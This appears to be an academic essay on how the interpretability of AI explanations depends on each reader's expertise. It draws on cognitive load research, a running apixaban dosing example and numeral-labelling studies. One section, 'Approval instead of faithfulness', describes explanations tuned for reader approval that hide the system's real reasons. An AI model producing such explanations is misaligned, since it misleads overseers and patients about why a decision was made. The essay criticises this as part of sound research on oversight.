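Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something "in understandable terms to a human", without specifying which human. Later in the paper, they list the user's expertise among the factors that may determine what kind of explanation works. They suggest that domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms facts they know, while a hospital ethicist may care mainly about whether the decisions are ethical.

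They offer these ideas as hypotheses and propose a large table of experimental results to find out which factors matter. Its rows are real tasks and its columns are explanation methods, so the reader appears only as a feature of the task. That works if one kind of person performs each task. But the apixaban prescription has three possible overseers, and a single row for "checking a dose" would average their results.

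Páez (2020) gives the reader a larger role in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. He argues that the purpose of an explanation is understanding, and that people differ too much in background knowledge and interests for one strategy to suit everyone. Scientists expect novices in their field to become experts, he points out, but nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who uses a model to become a computer scientist. Páez is writing about AI expertise, but domain expertise raises the same problem, since nobody expects the patient's son to become a cardiologist.

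In a medical example from *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017), a doctor explains a diagnosis to a patient by mentioning a few high-level indicators from the tests, but takes colleagues through the technical steps from symptoms and results to the diagnosis. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and adds that this depends on the observer's task and background knowledge. Zhong also distinguishes the analyst who examines a system from the recipient who reads the analyst's account, because the two may interpret the same display differently. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* includes people affected by a decision among those who must be able to understand the system, and treats them as the most important group. By that standard, the son's difficulty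 matters even when a cardiologist has approved the dose.

Philosophers of science had a similar argument decades earlier. De Regt (2019), in *From Explanation to Understanding*, recounts how Carl Hempel excluded understanding from the philosophy of explanation because it is relative to individuals, and left it to psychologists. De Regt has tried to bring it back with a test of whether scientists find a theory intelligible. According to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a theory passes if scientists in a given context can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. The apixaban rule passes for the cardiologist because she sees at once that losing weight can lower the recommended dose but never raise it. Which theories count as intelligible can also change over time, according to de Regt and Dieks (2003)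 in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*.

### The argument from chunking

The psychology of expertise supports the relational view through an argument with four premises.

1. To understand or check an explanation, a reader must relate its parts in working memory, which holds only a few items.
2. The number of items that an explanation takes up depends on the chunks its reader already has.
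3. Readers with different training have different chunks.
4. An explanation is interpretable to the extent that it lets its reader understand the output or the system.

It follows that one explanation can be interpretable to one reader and much less so to another.

Premise 1 is true of only some explanations. It holds when the reader has to compare distant parts, for instance to notice that page ten contradicts page one. But someone working through a checklist can finish each line before starting the next, without having to remember the others. Lipton notes that a decision tree's total size can grow much faster than the number of steps needed for one prediction, so a person may be able to follow a single case through a tree that is too large to take in whole. In such cases, a reader who lacks chunks may only be slower, like the weaker chess players who copied a board piece by piece.

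Studies of chess players strongly support premise 2, although most measured only recall. People can hold about the same number of items in working memory, but they differ in how much each item contains. This difference is a response to defenders of the artefact view, who might argue that the shared limit should make a long explanation hard for everyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim use "cognitive chunks" both for the way a user organises information and for the basic units of an explanation. Counting the reader's chunks requires information about the reader, whereas a computer can count the units of an explanation without it.

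The reply is right about extreme cases, since nobody can hold ten thousand unrelated weights in mind and anyone can hold a rule with one condition. Developers can therefore use size as a quick first filter. Size is least informative for explanations of middling length, which a specialist can hold in mind but a novice can't.

The evidence for premise 3 comes mostly from comparing people with different amounts of training. People with the same training tend to resemble one another, like the expert programmers who grouped a language's commands similarly. This weakens Hempel's reason for leaving understanding to psychologists, because a property can depend on the kind of reader without varying unpredictably between individuals. The correct dose of apixaban also depends on the patient, and the label still gives it exactly. A developer could name a class of readers, such as physicians who prescribe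 the drug every week, and test a sample of them.

Someone who holds the artefact view can reject premise 4, which is a definition. They might call an explanation interpretable if a suitably trained person could follow it, whether or not the actual reader can. Psychological findings cannot rule out that usage. The choice of definition makes little practical difference, though, because the hospital would still have to find out whether the physician on duty is suitably trained.

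The argument also leaves out a simpler reason why interpretability depends on the reader. The system's sentence about age and creatinine is short enough for anyone to hold in mind, but the general physician couldn't check it because he didn't know one number.

### Readers who may study first

People can learn, so a reader who can't understand an explanation today may understand it next month. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take this possibility furthest. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain neural networks by the causal processes inside them. They accept that which explanation is best depends on the concepts the interpreter starts with and on what the interpreter wants to do with the explanation. But they also put forward a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which is that, at least for intelligent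 systems within some class of complexity, people can understand everything important to a system's behaviour (the strong form) or most of it (the weak form). To do so, people may need enough time, concise explanations and memory aids.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write $C_M$ for the machine's concepts and $C_H$ for those the human interpreter understands. The difficulty lies in the set

$$C_M \setminus C_H$$

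which contains the concepts that the machine has and the human lacks. Effort or a good translation may bring some of them within reach. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest alien concepts, and say that interpretability research may be fundamentally flawed if these are common and important. They offer their principle as a conjecture, without arguments for it, and leave the class of complexity for others to define.

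The study view is of little use to an overseer unless someone states how long the reader has to study. Without a limit, the system's sentence about apixaban would count as interpretable to anyone capable of finishing a medical degree. Setting one lets researchers test whether the sentence is interpretable to a given reader. The son might need five minutes to learn the three cut-offs, but years to learn when a good cardiologist would depart from them. The task usually sets the limit. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a bedside decision with a scientist who has hours or days to inspect a model.

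Study also changes the reader. After several years of training in cardiology, the son would no longer be a novice, and an explanation he could then understand might still be unclear to other patients' sons. The study view is best understood as the relational view with time allowed for study.

### What does not depend on the reader

Faithfulness is the clearest example of a property that stays the same for every reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it by comparing an explanation with the network layer by layer. If the explanation predicts intermediate values $s_i$ at layer $i$, and the network actually produces $x_i$, the explanation is faithful to the extent that

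$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{for every layer } i$$

over a chosen set of inputs. No person appears in the definition. An explanation that predicts the network's final answers by a different route would fail this test, even if every prediction was right.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that whether something is an explanation does not depend on its audience. They discuss an 18-layer neural network that classifies breast density in mammograms. Someone could explain one classification by listing every weight, the network's structure and the numbers that encode the image, and then deducing the output. They count this as an explanation even though hardly anyone would learn much from it, and they hold that adding more detail would not make it any less of one. They think understanding does vary between people, so an engineer may understand an explanation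 that a radiologist can't.

They then define "interpretation" more narrowly than most researchers do, as something a person does to an explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. The person might restrict the explanation to a single patient, or replace an unexplained variable $v$ with the words "radiologically white tissue". Interpretability is the ability to provide such an interpretation. This account has features of both the artefact view and the relational view, since the original explanation does not depend on the reader, but whether the new one is easier to understand does. The phrase "radiologically white tissue", for example, will help a radiologist more than it helps the patient.

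*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) starts from a similar case, in which a boy receives a correct answer that he cannot understand, but favours theories that take account of the audience. It argues that there would be little point in explaining AI systems if their users could not understand the explanations. It also acknowledges that such theories have a problem, because a wildly inaccurate or deceptive explanation may be useful to somebody, depending on what they want. The Notre Dame review raises a related worry that de Regt's account might accept a just-so story, an explanation made up to fit the facts.

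The objection is a good reason to measure faithfulness separately from understanding. It doesn't restore the artefact view, because a faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who has to approve the dose. Páez and Rudin disagree about how much unfaithfulness to tolerate. Páez accepts simplified models that are not entirely faithful if they help people understand, just as scientists accept idealisations. Rudin argues that users cannot trust an explanation that matches the original model 90% of the time, because they don't know which 10% is wrong.

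### A score for each reader

A score makes the three positions easier to compare. Let $Q(M, r, E)$ be the proportion of test cases in a fixed task for which reader $r$, given explanation $E$ of system $M$, reaches the right verdict for the right reason. The strict artefact view implies that $Q$ is the same for every reader. On a more plausible version, readers can score differently as long as they all rank the explanations in the same order. The study view replaces $r$ with $r_T$, the same person after $T$ hours of study.

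Suppose each reader must reach some required score $q_r$. The claim that one explanation serves every reader is then

$$\exists E\ \forall r:\quad Q(M,r,E) \ge q_r$$

and the claim that every reader has some explanation that serves is

$$\forall r\ \exists E:\quad Q(M,r,E) \ge q_r$$

If one explanation works for everyone, then each reader has an explanation that works for them. But each reader could have one without any single explanation working for everyone, because the cardiologist and the son may need different texts.

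Participants in an online forum discussion about AI transparency proposed a similar score and drew a matching distinction between methods. A learner-agnostic method looks for the single explanation that does best across a range of readers, either on average or for the reader who does worst. A learner-specific method may give different readers different explanations. One participant expected that as models grow more complex, explanations will have to become more learner-specific to work reasonably well.

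The scores below are invented. They compare a technical note with a text that spells out each step.

| Reader | Technical note | Stepwise text | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Generalist | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Novice | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Worst score | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A developer who wants the best average will choose the technical note, although it gives the novice almost no help, while one who wants the best worst case will choose the stepwise text, although it serves the specialist much less well. Giving each reader the better text raises the average to 0.77. Even the modest version of the artefact view fails in this example, because the specialist and the novice rank the two texts in opposite orders. Experiments are needed to find out how often real readers disagree like this.

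Which text has the higher average score also depends on the mix of readers. If a share $p$ of them are novices and the rest are split equally between specialists and generalists, the technical note averages $0.875 - 0.675p$ and the stepwise text $0.60 - 0.05p$. The averages are equal at $p = 0.44$, and the stepwise text has the higher average above that share, so a change in readership can reverse the ranking without any change to the texts.

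Suppose a hospital requires a score of 0.90 from the specialist, who makes the final decision, 0.75 from the generalist and 0.50 from the novice. At least one text meets each requirement, but no text meets all three. A developer who tested the note only on specialists would report a score of 0.95 and might call the system interpretable without knowing how generalists or novices would score.

Tailored explanations have drawbacks that the table leaves out. Someone has to write and check each version and know who will read it. Two overseers with different texts may also not notice that they disagree. The hospital could give everyone both texts, but that would slow the specialist down. *Explanation for Whom?* proposes a single record of each decision, with labeled answers to several legitimate questions and any differences between the answers left visible. It argues against seeking either one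 best explanation or a separate one for each audience.

### What differs between readers

Readers differ in their vocabulary, the size of the steps they can follow, the background facts they know and the task they have to perform. Each difference needs its own remedy, so a developer who knows only that a reader is a novice doesn't know what to change.

Vocabulary is the easiest problem to fix. The son may not know the word "creatinine", and a short definition will help him and take only a second or two of the cardiologist's time, but it won't let him check the dose.

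Step size is how much reasoning an explanation leaves out between one line and the next. The cardiologist can go straight from "age 83, 68 kg, creatinine 1.3" to "5 mg". The son needs to see that 83 is at least 80, that 68 is more than 60, that 1.3 is less than 1.5, and that one criterion is fewer than two. Writing out these steps helps him but slows her down. It may also hide the overall structure of a longer argument, for example if a routine comparison takes up as much space as the step on which the conclusion depends.

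Background facts are harder to supply, because the reader has to be able to trust them. Stating the cut-off of 1.5 would be enough for the general physician, who already knows what to do with it. But if the system got the number wrong, he might approve the wrong dose with more confidence than before. A link to the FDA label would be safer than another sentence from the system, though he would need time to read it. Some background is too large to fit in an explanation, such as a cardiologist's sense of which patients are likely to bleed.

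An explanation can work for one reader and fail for another with the same knowledge if their tasks differ. NIST (2021), the US standards agency, links the interpretation of a model's output to the system's purpose and to its users' goals, values and preferences. *Explanation for Whom?* describes a developer and a regulator who study the same chart of influential inputs and disagree about whether it explains anything, because they have different questions. An explanation that lets one cardiologist judge a single prescription may be no use to an equally knowledgeable colleague who is auditing the whole system.

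## How added concepts and added detail affect different readers

Developers who want more people to understand an explanation usually define terms that readers may not know, or write out steps that an expert would skip. Both additions take time to read, and whether they are worth the time depends largely on what the reader already knows.

### Rules about aliens

Lage and colleagues measured these burdens in their experiments with imaginary aliens. Participants read short sets of rules that supposedly showed how a machine learning system chose meals or medicines for an alien. Under one rule, the system might recommend vegetables or spices if the alien is calm and the weather is sunny. A dictionary on the same screen listed which foods counted as grains. Each question concerned a different alien, which discouraged people from carrying over what they had just learned.

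The researchers varied the length of the rule set, the number of new concepts in it, and how often the same condition recurred. A new concept was a combination of conditions that the rules used more than once. In the named version, a separate line named the combination, and later rules used only that name. In the embedded version, the rules spelled out the combination each time. An apixaban text could likewise define "reduced-dose patient" once and then use the phrase, or list the criteria each time they are needed.

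Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, testing each of the three variations once with recipes and once with medicines. They recruited 900 people, 150 per experiment, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They excluded everyone who failed the practice questions and six people who took more than five minutes on a single question. That left 62 people in the concept experiment with recipes and 55 in the one with medicines. The table gives the estimated change in response time, counting only correct answers.

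| Change to the rules | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more concept | 5.9 s slower | 6.0 s slower |
| Concepts embedded instead of named | 7.9 s faster | 13.0 s faster |
| One more line | 1.0 s slower | 1.2 s slower |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.6 s slower | 2.4 s slower |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 s slower | 1.9 s slower |

A new concept slowed readers five or six times as much as a new line did. Both effects of concepts were significant for recipes and medicines, while the effect of repetition was significant for neither. Lage and colleagues write that the effects of extra lines and terms were significant only for recipes, but the p-values they list indicate that these effects were significant only for medicines.

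None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think people therefore slowed down instead of making more mistakes. The study also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which may have removed the people most likely to make mistakes. An overseer with 30 seconds per case can't slow down, so the extra load might lead to errors.

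### A definition is not yet a chunk

Naming the concepts slowed readers down, which is surprising because writers usually expect a good definition to make a text easier. The named version had one extra line per concept, or three on average, but at about a second a line that explains less than half of the delay. Lage and colleagues suggest that rules with names were harder to scan than rules with embedded concepts, which kept everything in one place. A reader who came across a name had to find its definition, check it against the alien, remember the result and return to the rule.

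Lage and colleagues call their new concepts "cognitive chunks", but reading a definition once does not store a chunk in long-term memory. Their participants were all novices by design, so the experiments measure the burden a concept places on someone who lacks the chunk. They did not test people who had known a concept for years, for whom its name may well save time. Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and colleagues (2016) in which intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster, but only when they recognised the concepts.

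Based on these figures, introducing a concept probably slows novices down unless it shortens the text by about six lines. This estimate is rough because the effects of added concepts and added lines were measured in separate experiments with different rule sets. The cardiologist can read "meets the criteria for the lower dose" almost instantly, and the phrase replaces several lines. The patient's son would do better with the criteria written out, at least if he has only one prescription to judge, though he would soon learn the phrase if he had fifty.

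Teachers sometimes deal with this by teaching the key concepts before the main task. *Rethinking pre-training* describes how this preparation reduces the mental load on novices when they reach the harder material, though the same preparation may only repeat what experts already know.

### Why help for novices can hinder experts

Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller and others have developed since the 1980s, offers an explanation. It starts from the limit on working memory and distinguishes two demands on it. Intrinsic load is the work that the material itself requires, and it grows with the number of unfamiliar elements that a reader must relate at once. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, for instance when a reader has to match a diagram with a caption on another page. In simplified form, a reader with working memory capacity $W$ can follow a text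 as long as

$$L_{\text{intrinsic}} + L_{\text{extraneous}} \le W$$

Chunks reduce intrinsic load, but a reader's knowledge can also turn useful guidance into extraneous load. That would produce the expertise reversal effect, which Kalyuga describes in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*. If the cardiologist and the son both receive a text that explains the apixaban rule line by line, the theory predicts roughly the following.

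1. The son doesn't know the rule. The text gives him the values that matter and compares each with its cut-off, so he needs to hold only one comparison in mind at a time.
2. The cardiologist has the rule as a template. She fills in the age, weight and creatinine and knows the right dose before she reaches the second comparison.
3. She can't safely skip the remaining lines, because one of them may contain a mistake or an exception.
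4. She therefore has to match each line with her own version of the rule, which takes more effort if the text orders the criteria differently.
5. That effort uses attention that she could have given to something else, such as the patient's other drugs.

This takes her a few extra seconds when the rule is this short, but it could make her lose track of an argument several pages long.

The blog post *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)* explains that designers should put all the necessary information together, so that readers don't have to search for it, but leave out anything unnecessary. Designers can follow both of these common pieces of advice only if they know the reader, because information that a novice needs may be redundant for an expert. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* cites an experiment in which a long verbal explanation beside an equation did not help advanced students,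 who could understand the equation by itself. In another experiment, summarised in *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education*, novices benefited from explanatory text beside an animation, while experts did better without it.

The most recent meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025), supports both halves of the effect. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, it combined 176 effects from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with more prior knowledge did better with less, by 0.428. If scores follow a normal curve, the average novice with strong support would outscore about 69% of novices without it, and the average knowledgeable learner with little support would outscore about 67% of knowledgeable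 learners given a lot. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

The "experts" in these studies often know much less about their subject than experts in a hospital do. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) created its "experts" by giving some of its 93 students a better introduction to statistics, with added examples and illustrations. The expertise reversal effect appeared when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it. If a better introduction can make later explanations less useful, an overseer's needs may change within an afternoon. But the result is weak evidence of how someone with twenty years of practice would respond.

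More support doesn't always help the people who know least. *Learning From Multiple Representations* points out that highlighting a word doesn't help someone who doesn't know what it means, so readers with moderate knowledge may gain the most. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* describes contradictory findings, including one in which worked examples particularly helped students who already knew more.

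Nearly all this research measures how well people learn, whereas an overseer has to judge a particular case. The explanation based on working memory should apply to both learning and judging. Learning & the Brain also mentions motivation, because heavy guidance can make knowledgeable students feel less independent. That may matter less to a cardiologist deciding whether to approve a prescription.

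### The same explanation for novices and experts

Few AI studies test the expertise reversal effect directly. The clearest case is an experiment by Paleja and colleagues in which people played Minecraft with an AI helper. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) summarise the results in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*. Novices did better when the helper reported its status, but not when they saw its full decision tree. Experts did worse when given explanations, presumably because reading them interrupted fast play. The helper followed hand-written rules, so the results may not carry over to systems that learn.

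Fernandes and Sardinha tested a trained agent in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players cook together. The agent explained its current subtask in text, in speech or not at all. Among 38 participants, they found no significant difference in performance. They assigned people to groups by type of explanation, not expertise, and many participants already knew video games well, so we can't tell from this experiment whether novices and experts respond differently. With only about 13 people in each group, they could also easily have missed an effect as large as those in the meta-analysis.

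Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, gave ten novices and ten experts in machine learning the same charts showing which inputs most affected a model's predictions. Novices rated the explanations somewhat higher, while experts more often found them incomplete, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). The groups differed in AI expertise, not in knowledge of the subject of the predictions. The comparison concerned their opinions of the charts, so it can't show which group understood them better.

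*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how experienced tutors and people with no tutoring experience judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately. An AI system advised them, giving its reasons in text or highlighting the relevant words. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved performance, and both made the task take longer. The novices gained more from the AI's help overall because they followed its mostly correct advice more consistently, while experienced tutors often overrode it.

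The largest of these studies, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on skin disease. Participants saw a medical image and an AI prediction with either a confidence level alone, similar images, a heat map of important regions, or a language model's reasoning in plain words (MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, the plain-language reasoning improved lay people's accuracy the most when the AI was right, by about 13%, but also made them more likely to trust the AI when it was wrong. Both effects were much weaker in people with clinical training.

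Clinical training may not explain the whole difference, because the groups had different tasks. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that lay people only had to tell melanoma from ordinary moles, while physicians had to choose between four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma. A fair test would give both groups the same images and choices.

Novices in these studies tended to like explanations more and to follow them more readily. There is much less evidence that the same explanation of an AI system can improve novices' performance while worsening experts', and the best example comes from a video game. The case for writing different explanations for different readers therefore still depends mostly on education research.

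### Estimating a reader's expertise

A system that tailors its explanations first has to find out what the reader knows. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) describes a system that estimates this for every question a user types, assigning one of five levels from novice to expert.

1. A language model estimates the user's usual level from ten of their earlier questions, each labelled with the level that the user reported.
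2. It examines what the new question asks for. A request for a definition suggests a lower level, while a question about an unusual application suggests a higher one.
3. It picks out the technical terms but treats them as weak evidence, since a novice can copy a term without understanding it.
4. It checks how the user typed those terms. Hesitation and corrections can lower the estimate, but fluent typing alone can't raise it.
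5. It normally moves the estimate by no more than one level from the user's usual one. A second model then writes an answer to suit that level.

Park and colleagues tested this on 1,270 questions from 40 participants, mostly university students of chemistry, computing or business. The estimates differed from users' own ratings by 0.40 levels on average, compared with 0.49 when the model saw only the text of the question, so typing added fairly little. The system was much better at identifying novices than experts, with F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.43 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Only 45 of the questions came from self-described experts on the topic. The study also disabled copying and pasting, but in ordinary use, pasted text could hide a user's typing rhythm.

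The invented scores for the technical note and the stepwise text show why such mistakes matter, since giving either the specialist or the novice the wrong text costs 0.35. Suppose that a share $p$ of the readers are novices, the rest are specialists, and the system misjudges a fraction $e$ of each group. Tailoring then beats giving everyone the same text only if

$$e < \min(p,\ 1-p)$$

If one reader in 20 is a specialist, a system that misclassifies the expertise of one reader in ten will do worse on average than one that gives every reader the stepwise text. A hospital could avoid many of these errors by using information it already has about its staff. But a job title is only a rough guide to expertise, since a cardiologist may be a novice when reviewing a prescription for a skin disease.

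Even when a language model correctly estimates a reader's expertise, it may not write at the right level. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) found that language models adapted medical explanations to patients' education but often still made them too complex.

### Explanations in the expert's own terms

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda by Barez at the University of Oxford, proposes a more ambitious kind of tailoring, in which a system would translate a model's internal workings into the language of the overseer's field. The system would first find the parts of the network that caused an output and work out what each part represents. For a doctor, it would then express those concepts in medical terms and connect them into a causal account, with the most influential factor first. The doctor would read, for example, that the model advised against surgery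 mainly because the patient is 72, and that it gave less weight to strong vital signs. The doctor could dispute that reasoning, which a list of neurons would not allow.

The translation can go wrong at each step. Barez notes that a component that responds to "patient age 72" may be detecting age, general risk or numbers above 50. If the system labels it "age" when it represents risk, the doctor will get a clear, familiar but false explanation. Barez would therefore test competing labels on cases that separate them, such as a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few.

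One of the agenda's own examples shows that an explanation can use medical language and still miss what a doctor would consider most important, which is why people who know the field should check the result. A patient has a cough and feels breathless after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. According to the explanation, the model neglected jet lag, which the example treats as the more reasonable diagnosis. The example never mentions a blood clot in the lungs, which many doctors would worry about first because it is dangerous and long flights make it more likely.

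### Approval instead of faithfulness

Tailoring also creates more ways to please readers without telling them more about what the system did. Suppose a developer keeps whichever version of an explanation each group rates most highly. Those ratings don't depend on how the system reached its output. If the system lowered the apixaban dose because of age alone, the son might prefer a warm sentence about protecting elderly patients to the true explanation, and the general physician might prefer one about kidney function, even though both sentences would hide the real reason.

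ExPerT's main result is that participants rated answers written for their reported level of expertise 4.36 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for ordinary answers. In a follow-up with 16 of the participants, answers written for their estimated level did almost as well as those written for their reported level. Park and colleagues also gave a quiz, but everyone had seen both kinds of answer to each question, so the scores can't show whether tailoring helped people learn. They instructed the model never to mention the user's level, so that participants could not tell which answer was tailored. That made the ratings fairer, but in everyday use, readers who didn't know an answer was tailored would have no reason to ask what it left out.

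Ratings also depend on how much time readers have. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) reports that novices who were short of time could favour concise answers even when these were less informative. Without time pressure, novices preferred the tailored answers, though that comparison included only four of them. An explanation can also make readers more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI's answer raised participants' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. When an explanation was added, accuracy was 48.8%, but confidence rose.

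Experts can also be misled when an explanation cites sources they respect. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians AI answers to dermatology questions, with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. When the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, physicians who thought none of the citations supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported it kept their own answer in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so the comparison doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds.

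The best safeguard is to settle the content of an explanation before adapting its wording. The developer would first record which factors led to the output and test that record by changing the inputs or the model's internal state. If the record names creatinine, changing the creatinine value should sometimes change the dose. Each tailored version could then define terms, reorder the facts or add routine steps, but it could not introduce a reason that is missing from the record. With $F(E)$ for faithfulness, $f_0$ for the minimum acceptable level and $D(r,E)$ for how well the reader tells right outputs from wrong ones, the developer would choose

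$$\max_E\ D(r,E) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(E) \ge f_0$$

Barez suggests suitable measures for $D$: how many known errors experts catch, how quickly they catch them, and how often they reject a correct output. The developer would need to measure these separately for each kind of reader, using errors that someone else has already confirmed.

An explanation can pass the faithfulness test and still mislead by omission. The system's original sentence about the 83-year-old woman would be unhelpful even if it gave the system's real reasons, because it omits the creatinine cut-off. The record should therefore mark the facts that every version must include, and someone who knows the field has to choose them. Readers should also be able to see that their version is tailored and to open the others. The general physician could then find the cut-off in the version written for the patient's son.

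## How domain knowledge affects error detection and confidence

Overseers seem to need more domain knowledge to notice when an AI system is wrong than to recognise when it is right. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which people checked an AI system's readings of handwritten numbers in a script they had never learned. They accepted most of the correct readings but rejected fewer than half of the wrong ones.

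### Familiar and unfamiliar numerals

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, asked 96 native English speakers to judge how a neural network had labelled images of handwritten digits. Half of the images showed the Arabic numerals that English speakers learn as children, and half showed numerals from Kannada, a language of southern India. The same people judged both sets, so a difference in ability or effort between groups can't explain the results.

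Before each set, participants saw a model image of every digit with its name, and the researchers told them that handwriting varies. They then judged 21 labels, 12 right and 9 wrong. Each labelled image came with three similar images from the network's training data as an explanation. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with the label and how helpful they found the explanation. Ford and Keane counted an agreement rating of 4 or 5 as accepting the label, and 1 or 2 as rejecting it.

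| Measure | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 77% | 43% |
| Average agreement with wrong labels | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Average time on correct labels | 11.5 s | 13.3 s |
| Average time on wrong labels | 15.4 s | 15.4 s |
| Helpfulness of explanations for correct labels | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of explanations for wrong labels | 3.49 | 3.71 |

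The percentages may overstate how well participants did. Together, participants judged 1,152 correct labels in each set, but the reported totals are 1,144 and 1,097, probably because Ford and Keane left out ratings of 3. If they also left out 3s for the wrong labels, participants rejected fewer than 43% of all the Kannada errors.

Participants spent just as long on the wrong Kannada labels as on the wrong Arabic ones, so haste does not explain why they missed more of the Kannada errors. They also rated the explanations for wrong Kannada labels 3.71 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, although they often had the wrong answer after seeing them.

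The gap could cause more trouble in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. The researchers chose the images so that 43% of the labels were wrong, but the network was about 96% accurate. Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 of its labels, 40 of them wrong, and accepts and rejects labels at the same rates as the participants.

| Result of checking 1,000 labels | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
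| Errors caught | 31 | 17 |
| Errors missed | 9 | 23 |
| Correct labels rejected | 3 | 95 |
| Share of rejections that are real errors | 91% | 15% |

A Kannada speaker who rechecked everything the novice rejected would find a real error only about one time in seven, and would never see the 23 errors the novice accepted. Real overseers might do worse, since people may look less carefully when errors are rare.

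### How far a category can vary

Ford and Keane think novices struggle because they don't know how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different digit. English speakers know that a handwritten 2 may or may not have a loop at the bottom, and that a closed loop at the top would make it an 8. Someone new to Kannada can compare an image with the model but can't tell whether a difference is a quirk of handwriting or makes it another digit. Most correct labels are still easy to accept because the image looks roughly like the model, but the same is often true of wrong labels, and only someone who knows the limits of the category can reject them.

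The general physician has the same problem with "raised creatinine", because he doesn't know where "raised" begins under the apixaban rule.

Showing similar images may even make errors harder for novices to spot. If the network mistakes an oddly written digit for another number, its nearest examples of that number may be odd in the same way, and a novice could take the resemblance as confirmation. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because everyone saw explanations. Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not help people find errors in Kannada, but they would have needed a group without examples to show that. An earlier study by Kenny and colleagues, which they describe, included such a group but used only Arabic numerals. People who saw examples still recognised the errors, but judged them to be less wrong than people who saw none did.

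Domain knowledge helps with only a narrow range of tasks. Ford and Keane cite work by Searston and Tangen in which fingerprint experts beat novices at matching prints but not at matching upside-down faces.

### Examples that help novices

The follow-up *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) showed people typical examples of the digit the network predicted, instead of training images close to the one being judged.

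1. It finds up to seven regions of the image that matter most when the network recognises that digit.
2. It builds a prototype of the digit by taking the median value of each pixel across all the training images of it.
3. It scores training images by how much they differ from the prototype in those regions, and shows the three with the lowest scores.

If $P_c$ is the prototype for digit $c$, $N$ is a training image and $M^i$ is a mask that keeps only the pixels in region $i$, the score is

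$$L(N) = \sum_{i=1}^{7} \left\lVert M^i \odot (N - P_c) \right\rVert_2^2$$

This formula does not include the image being judged, so the examples show what the digit usually looks like and probably reveal less about why the network chose it for this image. When the label is wrong, the reader sees three ordinary examples of that digit beside an image that doesn't match them. The method seems to give up some faithfulness to make the answer easier to check.

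Ford and Keane compared the old and new kinds of example by having two groups, 98 English speakers in total, judge 36 Kannada labels, half of them wrong. The group that saw the new kind was right 70% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group, and took 12.9 seconds per label instead of 15.7. They also agreed less with wrong labels (2.49 against 2.83) and about as much with correct ones. But the two groups gave similar ratings for helpfulness, trust and satisfaction, so those ratings alone would not have shown the benefit.

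Even after improving by five percentage points, novices still made many mistakes, and this study also had no group without explanations. Typical examples show the middle of a category, but novices also need to know where it ends. Ford and Keane cite earlier research by Doyle and colleagues, which found that examples near a boundary were often more informative than those closest to the case being explained. For the general physician, a good pair would be one patient whose creatinine of 1.5 counts towards the lower dose and another whose creatinine of 1.4 does not.

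### The illusion of explanatory depth

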